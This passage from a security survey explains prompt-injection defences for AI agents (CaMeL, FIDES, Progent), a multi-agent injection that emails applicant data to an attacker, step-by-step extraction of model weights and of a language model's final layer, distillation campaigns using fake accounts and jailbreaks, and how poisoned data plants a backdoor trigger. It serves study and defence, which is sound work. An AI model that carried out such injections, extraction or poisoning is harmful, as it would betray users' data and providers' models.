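5. **It checks the tags before it sends anything.** A fixed policy might allow the email only if the recipient may read the report. A colleague's address passes. The outsider's address fails, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

The last step doesn't use a language model, so instructions in the notes can't override the check. The outsider also can't add a step, such as forwarding the user's other files, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the notes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one.

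Willison had proposed the two-model design in 2023, but without the tags. CaMeL's designers pointed out that this left the design vulnerable. Without the tags, the planted address would have gone straight from the quarantined model into the email, and the outsider would have received the report.

Tags without the two models wouldn't work either. Once an ordinary agent has read the notes, everything it does afterwards counts as derived from untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, points out that a policy requiring trusted content could then never be satisfied, so the agent could never send an email.

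CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the right person gets the report. If the planted line names a different colleague who is also allowed to read it, the check passes. The attacker has still influenced the outcome, but only within what the policy allows.

### FIDES and Progent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which also tags data and checks the tags before the agent acts. The tags record whether data is trustworthy and whether it is secret. The main difference is that FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes, and hides selected untrusted results from the planning model so that they don't taint every later decision.

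*Progent* (2025) puts a set of rules between the agent and its tools, stating which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. Ordinary code checks each call against the rules, but Progent doesn't track where data came from. A language model can write the rules from the user's request and revise them as the task goes on. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent without rewriting it, which they can't do with CaMeL.

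This approach is hard to apply to the request to send the report, because nobody knows the recipient's address until the agent has read the notes. The first set of rules can allow the agent to read the notes, fetch the report and send one email. But they must either allow any address in the company or let a model fill in the address later, after it has seen text that the attacker may have written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an injection in a tool's result could cause this update to loosen the rules. It also notes that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, and that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand.

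### Simpler designs that give up flexibility

Many products don't need a general-purpose agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build a more limited one. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
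|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for that document |
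| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only through named placeholders | Change the value behind a placeholder |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change data that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

A shop's support bot could use the action selector to translate a customer's question into one of a few fixed actions, such as showing a link to the last order. Nothing in the order record could make the bot do anything else.

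Map-reduce works better for the recruiting tool that scores CVs. A separate model would read each CV and return only a number, so an instruction hidden in one CV could still raise that candidate's score but couldn't lower anyone else's.

### What the limits cost

CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent with no defence, according to the comparison by Narisetty and colleagues. It also uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The lower completion rate and extra tokens seem acceptable for an assistant that can send confidential files, but probably not for one that only looks up train times.

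*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports a "modest loss in utility" for FIDES on the same benchmark. Progent's effect on utility depends heavily on the model. When Narisetty and colleagues ran it with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. The loss might well be smaller with a stronger model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an extended version of CaMeL tended to lose less utility with more capable models.

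Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still struggles to think through such policies and is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to do it.

### Have these limits faced adaptive attackers?

Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have mostly tested CaMeL, FIDES and Progent on fixed sets of attacks. The twelve broken defences had looked strong when tested the same way. CaMeL was not among the twelve, and five of the researchers who attacked them had helped design CaMeL.

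The objection has less force against CaMeL than against a filter, because test results are the only evidence that a filter works. CaMeL's main guarantee follows from its construction, since a program with no payment step can't make a payment, whatever the notes contain. That guarantee still depends on parts that need testing, such as the policies, the tags and the interpreter's code.

Progent has more to prove, because a language model can write and revise its rules. Narisetty and colleagues therefore aimed an adaptive attack at the revising model. Their injections presented the malicious action as a harmless step that already had approval. These are the average success rates over three runs in three simulated applications:

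| Condition | Banking | Slack | Workspace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 19.0% | 58.3% | 0.0% | 25.8% |
| Progent, standard attack | 1.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped, but the last row is weak evidence of its resistance to adaptive attackers. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which a real attacker would just use instead. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording meant for the revising model also made the agent less likely to obey. The workspace column isn't evidence of resistance either, since the attack failed there even with no defence. The researchers, who work for a company that builds its own agent-security tools on this approach, call the result preliminary and say that stronger attacks remain untested.

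*AutoDojo* is better evidence, because its attacker had already succeeded against other defences. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, five of which kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on a GPT-4o-mini agent. The adaptive attacker then raised its success rate against four of those five, all but Progent. Progent's designers also reported low success rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, when they attacked the model that revises its rules.

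Fixed checks have held up much better than filters so far, but nobody seems to have attacked them as persistently as Nasr and colleagues attacked the twelve defenses, using skilled people and a lot of computing power. An attack that reaches its goal using only actions the rules permit would be an especially useful test.

### Harm that the checks allow

A check on tags is reliable only if the tags are correct. These systems normally treat whatever the user types as trusted, so a stranger's text gets the wrong tag when a user pastes it in. In FIDES, according to Narisetty and colleagues, data that a developer forgets to tag counts as trusted. This default is dangerous because an oversight removes the protection without warning.

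Labels can also be lost when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

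The first two agents correctly treated the injection as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the injection and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Multi-CaMeL addresses this gap by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels and keeping the tags attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks, but it didn't provide the guarantee that is the main reason to use CaMeL, and an attacker who knows about the gap can target it.

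Information can also leak without any tagged value reaching the wrong person. Suppose a program fetches a public web page only if a private file mentions a merger. Whoever runs the page can see whether the request arrived, and so learn whether the file mentions a merger. An error that stops the program before a visible action can leak information in the same way. Security researchers call these leaks side channels, and CaMeL's designers demonstrated both kinds against their own system.

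According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL has a strict mode that addresses both of those cases by also tracking which decisions depended on private data. CaMeL's designers discussed a third leak, through timing, but their example needs a clock, which programs in CaMeL can't use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that timing leaks can persist anyway, and suggests making the interpreter take the same time whatever the private data contains. A leak like the one in the merger example reveals only a yes or no each time, so stealing a document this way is much slower than having the assistant email it.

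False text is a bigger problem for most users. An attacker who plants a misleading claim in a document can distort a summary without triggering any forbidden action. CaMeL explicitly does not aim to prevent this, and Progent checks only tool calls. An assistant could repeat a planted claim that a supplier has passed its safety audit, and a manager could sign the contract because of it, without any of the software's checks failing.

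How much protection is possible also depends on how much the user specifies. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests into three groups. In the first, the user states the action and all its details. In the second, the user states the action but leaves details to the content, as with the colleague's address in the meeting notes. In the third, the user asks the agent to do whatever the content says. Attacks succeeded much more often in the third group.

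CaMeL can protect the request to send the report because the user chose the action and only one untrusted value needs checking. If the user instead says "deal with whatever is in my inbox", the emails have to determine the actions, so there is no trusted plan to check the agent's actions against. The usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve each action, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions too. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which ones an agent could do securely.

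## Model extraction through a model's answers

In model extraction, an attacker collects a model's answers and uses them to recover its parameters or copy its behaviour. Jailbreaks and prompt injections make a model do something its provider or user didn't want, but extraction can succeed even when the model answers every query as intended. The provider can't simply stop giving answers, because they are what it sells.

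### Four things called "stealing a model"

Suppose a bank charges other firms to use a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. "Stealing" this model could mean any of four things:

- **Recovering its parameters.** The attacker works out some or all of the weights.
- **Matching its outputs.** The attacker builds a copy that gives nearly the same answer to every input. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, call this goal fidelity.
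- **Matching its skill.** The attacker's model predicts repayment as accurately as the bank's, but may be wrong about different borrowers. Carlini and colleagues call this goal accuracy.
- **Copying the weight files.** The attacker breaks into the bank's server and downloads the model.

If the bank's model wrongly rejects every beekeeper, a high-fidelity copy will reject them too. A model that only matches the original's accuracy might approve beekeepers and wrongly reject other applicants.

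Copying the weight files is ordinary theft, because the thief could take the bank's customer database the same way. Intrusions into AI companies' business systems are also an ordinary IT security problem. The other three work through the AI component.

Two related attacks target the training data instead of the model. Membership inference means working out whether the training data included a particular record, such as one patient's file. Training-data extraction means getting a model to output text or images that it memorised during training.

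### Exact recovery from three queries

Some models are simple enough for an attacker to recover exactly. A logistic model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, gives the probability

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))*

The owner keeps the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b secret. But the attacker can undo the outer part of the formula by converting each probability into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). This leaves a simple equation:

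*log-odds = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b*

There are three unknowns, so three well-chosen queries are enough.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | Log-odds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ = −1 |

The attacker now has the whole model and can compute its output for any other input without querying the original. For example, for the input (3, 1), the log-odds are 3 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.881.

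Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on commercial services. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries almost always determine them. All the cloud services they investigated returned confidence values with many digits, so rounding wasn't much of an obstacle.

Researchers trained models in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's models, then extracted them through the public interface. Extracting one logistic model on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

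Decision trees need a different method because they have no equation to solve. A tree applies a series of tests to the input and ends at one of many leaves. The confidence value often differs from leaf to leaf, so an attacker can use it to identify the leaf. By changing the inputs step by step and looking for a new confidence value, the researchers could map the tree. Mapping two trees on the BigML service took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. At BigML's prices of $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, the larger attack would have cost roughly $20 at most.

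People may extract a model to avoid future fees or to help them attack the original. For example, someone who extracts a spam filter can study the copy to find messages that get past the original. Extraction therefore gives a black-box attacker nearly the same advantages as a white-box one.

The obvious defence is to return only the label, such as "will repay", without a confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues still produced copies that agreed with several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. The extra queries help protect an expensive service, but do little for one that charges a few dollars per thousand queries.

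### The final layer of a language model

Large language models are far too complicated to recover this way, but their last step is simple. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities.

The hidden state is much shorter than the list of scores, and Carlini and colleagues exploited this difference. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden states of typical models contain a few thousand numbers.

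For example, suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. Its final layer multiplies the first number by (1, 0, 2, 1) and the second by (0, 1, 1, −1), then adds the results.

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores for the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 7, 2) |
| Second | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 4, −1) |
| Third | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 3, 3) |

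An attacker who sees only the scores can notice that the third list equals the first minus the second. Every further prompt will also give some mixture of the first two lists, so the hidden state must contain two numbers. Engineers call this count the hidden dimension.

The same lists nearly reveal the final layer. The attacker knows that its weights, like the scores, are mixtures of the first two lists, but not which mixtures. Several versions of the layer would give exactly the same scores if the earlier layers changed to match. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attacker can fully remove this ambiguity from the scores of a standard language model.

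In real models, rounding errors prevent any list from being a perfect mixture of the others, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in how much each extra list adds. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, the drop came almost exactly at the true dimension of 2,048. Their estimate was correct or off by one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to effectively use only 757 of its dimensions.

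Commercial services didn't hand out the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. An attacker could therefore do the following:

1. Send a prompt and note the likeliest token, which serves as a reference.
2. Send it again with a large bias on four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the reference.
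3. Compare each of the four with the reference and subtract the known bias. This gives their original scores relative to the reference.
4. Repeat with the next four tokens until the list is complete.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, getting one full list takes about 25,000 queries, and the attacker needs more lists than the model has hidden dimensions. Finding only the number of hidden dimensions takes fewer queries because part of each list is enough. OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed the results.

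| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the two withheld figures. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

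A conventional review might well have approved those interfaces, because the bias setting and the log-probabilities both worked as documented and customers had good uses for each. Spotting the leak required knowing how the final layer works. Once it was found, the providers could respond by changing ordinary code.

**The attack did not recover most of the model.** LLaMA 7B has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its final layer has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the model. The final layer of LLaMA 65B is about 0.4% of the model.

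The attack works because the final layer only multiplies and adds. The layers below it also apply non-linear operations, so their outputs aren't simple mixtures of a few fixed lists. Researchers have recovered entire small networks by making tiny changes to the input and measuring the effect. That method doesn't work on language models, which take whole tokens as input, are much larger, and report their outputs with limited precision. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for getting past the last layer. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer itself, although the hidden dimension gives some indication of a model's total size.

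### Copying skill by distillation

A competitor doesn't need the weights if it can train its own model to do the same work. Distillation means training one model, often called the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. The student ends up with different weights and usually a different design. In terms of the bank example, distillation copies the teacher's skill and doesn't need to reproduce its answer to every input.

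The original distillation technique, from 2015, trained the student to match the teacher's full probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, points out that commercial services don't reveal enough for this. The term now mostly refers to training on "synthetic data", which is text written by a model.

A teacher can also grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning or write thousands of practice tasks. Its most valuable outputs are often reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer, because a student can learn the method from them as well as the result.

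Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about doing it to someone else's model without permission.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through over 16 million exchanges with it, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

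Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used commercial proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

Many of the prompts looked harmless. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt any consultancy might write, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic says the campaigns were identifiable because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

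Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases confirmation from other companies that saw the same behaviour:

- **DeepSeek:** accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced them to specific researchers.
- **Moonshot:** the data attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
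- **MiniMax:** the timing matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These are the sort of clues that investigators use for any online fraud, and together they make a fairly strong case that the companies were involved. The exact counts are less certain, because Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish the logs, and because a proxy network that mixes many customers' requests makes it hard to tell who sent each one.

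None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Much of the public defence has come from others in China. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation common practice and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In the quoted remarks, Tian defends distillation but does not address the fake accounts.

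### Larger numbers and a government response

Uren (2026) notes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that in February OpenAI and Google also reported distillation campaigns from China. According to Caixin (2026), OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives that DeepSeek had repeatedly tried to distil leading models. The company said most of the hostile activity it saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

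The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, from more than 3,500 accounts (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). The two periods overlap, so the counts shouldn't be added together.

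The September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026) puts the total at almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic linked the Alibaba accounts to one another because they all used the same fixed prompt, meant to extract Claude's reasoning.

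Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of that reasoning. The distillers obtained more of it by disguising the request as an ordinary task. This was a jailbreak, because Anthropic had configured the model to withhold the full text. Attackers can therefore combine classes of attack, using a jailbreak to get better material for extraction.

The US government took up the issue in April. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) criticises the American position but gives a useful chronology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. On 22 April, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The next day, the White House issued a memorandum in which it called for the government and companies to share information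 and promised to explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. It also accepted that legitimate distillation is essential to the AI industry. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad.

A presidential memorandum followed on 5 June, requiring government agencies to partner with companies to protect advanced models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China warned of countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese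 AI models.

American companies disagree about a crackdown. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. According to Caixin, the signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction. Some have a commercial interest in this, since Nvidia sells chips to model developers and Hugging Face hosts models for download.

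### How much did the copying help?

Anthropic's February account shows how many exchanges took place, but it can't show how much Claude's answers improved the other companies' models. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without those answers, and comparing the two, which only the accused companies could do.

Lambert roughly estimated from the February numbers that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. If Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the two companies would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens in one fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, and enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

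But Lambert, writing in Interconnects, calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers make the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The best models also depend increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Lambert concludes that Anthropic was right to be concerned but that distillation was probably not crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training abilities.

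Lambert's argument about reinforcement learning is incomplete, because a teacher model can still supply the tasks and grade the attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert doubted that this grading was part of a live training run, because the requests were spread so widely across accounts.

The later numbers also weaken his conclusion. If the almost 200 million exchanges reported in September were as long as he assumed, they would contain 2 to 5 trillion tokens, over a hundred times the size of the Olmo dataset. The exchanges may well have been shorter, and nobody outside the companies knows how many ended up in training.

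The security agencies go much further than Lambert. They infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. This inference is weak, because a company could send a hundred million queries and still make most of its progress through its own work. Fudan University also points to original designs by DeepSeek that make models cheaper to run, which nobody could copy from Claude's answers.

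Some details in the advisory are also odd. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published. These details don't mean that the campaigns didn't happen, but they make the lists poor evidence of what each model gained from distillation.

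### Is unauthorised distillation an attack?

The argument that it is has three premises:

1. A leading model's abilities are valuable, and the provider sells their use without offering them for copying.
2. The distiller obtains them by deception and against the provider's terms.
3. This harms the provider and possibly the public.

If all three hold, distillation looks like other attacks on confidentiality, except that the attacker gets the secret gradually, through the model's correct answers.

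The first premise is hard to deny, because developing such a model costs billions of dollars and a competitor who can copy part of the result cheaply has an advantage. The main objection is that the customer has paid for the answers. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and the security agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk. A person who buys a cookbook may use its recipes to open a restaurant, so perhaps a company that buys answers should be free to learn from them.

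Unlike cookbook sellers, model providers have long set terms that prohibit using outputs to build competing models. But breaking these terms is normally a matter for contract law, and Interconnects notes that no provider had acted against smaller developers who ignored the rule. Two well-known academic models, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, used data from GPT models.

The second premise is therefore strongest when the distiller lied to get access. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false identities to avoid a ban has committed a fairly ordinary kind of deception, whatever it does with the answers. A developer who uses their real name and trains a small model on answers they paid for has broken a rule openly, and calling both attackers hides that important difference.

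Critics also accuse the AI companies of a double standard, because they trained their own models on other people's text. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. That was about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, mocked Anthropic for complaining about theft.

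This is a fair criticism of the word "theft", but it doesn't make the fake accounts acceptable. In the lawsuit, the court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but it let the claims about pirated copies go ahead. By analogy, training on a model's answers might be lawful while the fraud used to collect them is not.

Fudan University's example of American companies doing the same thing is less convincing. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first didn't credit Moonshot. That is a separate complaint from distillation, which Cursor didn't need because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use.

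A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin that neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, and that this is why American companies have lobbied instead of suing.

The third premise combines a commercial harm with a claim about national security. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a model trained on coding answers sees few examples of refusing to help with a bioweapon. But Anthropic reports no tests of the accused companies' models, and a model with weak refusals is dangerous however its developers trained it. The harm added by distillation depends on how much dangerous ability came from Claude, which nobody has measured.

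The other security claim concerns export controls on advanced chips. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that the controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, and that its developers are trying to get around this shortage. Lambert partly agrees, describing distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. He thinks getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. He concludes that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation, which seems almost impossible to prevent fully.

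The argument therefore holds against distillation through fake accounts or jailbroken reasoning, even if the copier gains little. It doesn't justify treating every breach of a provider's terms as a security incident. For a security assessment, it is more useful to distinguish the two weaknesses involved. Fake accounts are an ordinary fraud problem, familiar to any online shop, but the copying would work even if the service were run perfectly and its customers were honest.

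### What the defences cost honest users

A service can defend against extraction by withholding confidence values, log-probabilities or reasoning. This works best against exact extraction. Removing the bias setting would have stopped the attack on the final layer, but developers use it for legitimate purposes, such as forcing a model to answer in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of tokens that the model must not produce, which would keep some of those uses. Another option is to let customers use either the bias setting or log-probabilities, but not both in one query. This makes their attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it.

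They also considered adding random noise to the scores, which makes them less useful to everyone, and padding the final layer with fake dimensions. In one demonstration, padding made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. Padding barely affects honest users, but it only hides the model's size.

None of this does much against ordinary distillation, because the student model learns from the text of the answers. Hiding the reasoning removes some of the best training material, but it also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached a conclusion.

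**Rate limits.** Accounts in the February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges each. With a limit of 100, the distillers would have needed 160,000 accounts for the same 16 million exchanges, which is inconvenient but may be possible for a proxy service that replaces banned accounts within hours. The same limit would make Claude useless to many programmers. In the Alibaba figures from September, the average was about 43,000 exchanges per account over three months, or nearly 500 a day. A limit aimed at accounts like those would affect fewer ordinary customers, though it would still affect businesses that run automated work.

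Limits across many accounts would be more effective, but the provider would have to pool records of what all its customers ask. Carlini and colleagues warn that this is a serious privacy risk.

Anthropic looks for model extraction by using classifiers and behavioural fingerprints to find repetitive prompts and coordinated accounts. It has also tightened identity checks in programmes for students, security researchers and startups, because fraudsters exploited those most often. Honest people in these groups now face more checks, and many of them are among those with the least money and time to deal with the extra work.

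The security agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. A startup could show the same pattern on the day it launches a popular product. Monitoring usage also can't detect a company that buys other people's conversations with a model, since the company sends no queries of its own. Martindale describes buying conversations as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

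The agencies also advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the stolen answers are less useful as training data. This defence could harm honest users more than any of the others. A customer mistaken for a distiller may rely on slightly worse answers for a medical or engineering decision and never find out, whereas one whose account is blocked by mistake can complain or go elsewhere. Distillers are more likely to notice, because according to NSA, CISA and FBI they already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

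**Watermarks.** A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. For example, software can use a secret key to pick half the vocabulary at each step and make those tokens slightly more likely. A student model trained on enough marked text may pick up the pattern, which would give the provider evidence of copying. The watermark doesn't prevent distillation, and rewording the answers before training weakens it. A strong pattern also makes the text slightly less natural for honest users. Code and mathematics are among the abilities distillers most want, but they often allow only one right next token, so the pattern has to be faint or the answers get worse. Even a clear match would have limited value until a court decides what the provider can claim.

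A provider could also keep its best model out of the programming interface and offer it only in its own products. Lambert considers this the natural choice for a company that sees distillation as an extreme risk, but doubts that any leading company will do it soon. Outside developers would be unable to build on the model, and a determined distiller could still collect its answers through the products.

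## Poisoned training data and backdoors in weights

In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change may be general, such as more errors everywhere or a constant preference for one brand of car. It may also be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger.

Poisoning training data is one way to create a backdoor, but either can occur without the other. Someone who edits the weights of a published model can install a backdoor without changing any training data. A spammer who reports thousands of junk emails as legitimate can poison a spam filter's training data without creating a backdoor.

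Data that nobody has tampered with can also teach a model something harmful. If a company rarely hired women in the past, a model trained on its records may score women lower. A tester can find this bias by comparing the scores of men and women. A backdoor is harder to find because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants during training, while an adversarial input exploits one the model already has. To fool an ordinary sign classifier, an attacker has to search for a sticker that works. Someone who can poison the training data could instead add pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them, labelled as speed limit signs. Once the model has been trained on these pictures, anyone can fool it by putting a yellow square on a stop sign, with no search and no access to the weights. A new model trained without those pictures wouldn't have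 the backdoor, but it would probably still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose a language model's training data includes a few hundred documents in which a strange phrase always comes before the attacker's chosen text.

1. The model reads a poisoned document up to the phrase and predicts an ordinary continuation. The document continues with the attacker's text, so the loss is large.
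2. Training adjusts the weights to make the attacker's text more likely. An adjustment that made it more likely everywhere would raise the loss on clean documents, and later training steps would reverse it.
3. An adjustment that acts only after the phrase costs nothing on clean documents, because the phrase never appears in them. Nothing in the clean data pushes against it.
4. Each further poisoned document strengthens this link.
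5. Benchmarks don't contain the phrase, so the finished model gets its usual scores.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a very small version of this problem exactly. Their classifier computes a score

*f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c*

and picks a class according to whether the score is positive. Without the middle term, this is an ordinary linear classifier. The middle term responds to the square of one feature, u·x. When all the data is clean, training sets β to zero and the term does nothing.

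The attacker adds a trigger of strength A to a fraction π of one class and mislabels those examples. If the feature lines up with the trigger, β grows in proportion to π × A². On an input with the trigger, the feature is about A, so the middle term shifts the score by an amount proportional to π × A⁴, and the model has learned to detect the trigger. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π², which is tiny when π is small.

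The fourth power helps the attacker. With 10,000 times less poison, the trigger has to be only 10 times stronger, compared with 100 times for a purely linear classifier. The ability to learn new features, which makes neural networks so useful, therefore also makes them easier to attack here. In a test based on handwritten 3s and 8s with 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger worked 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it.

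### How an outsider gets text into a training set

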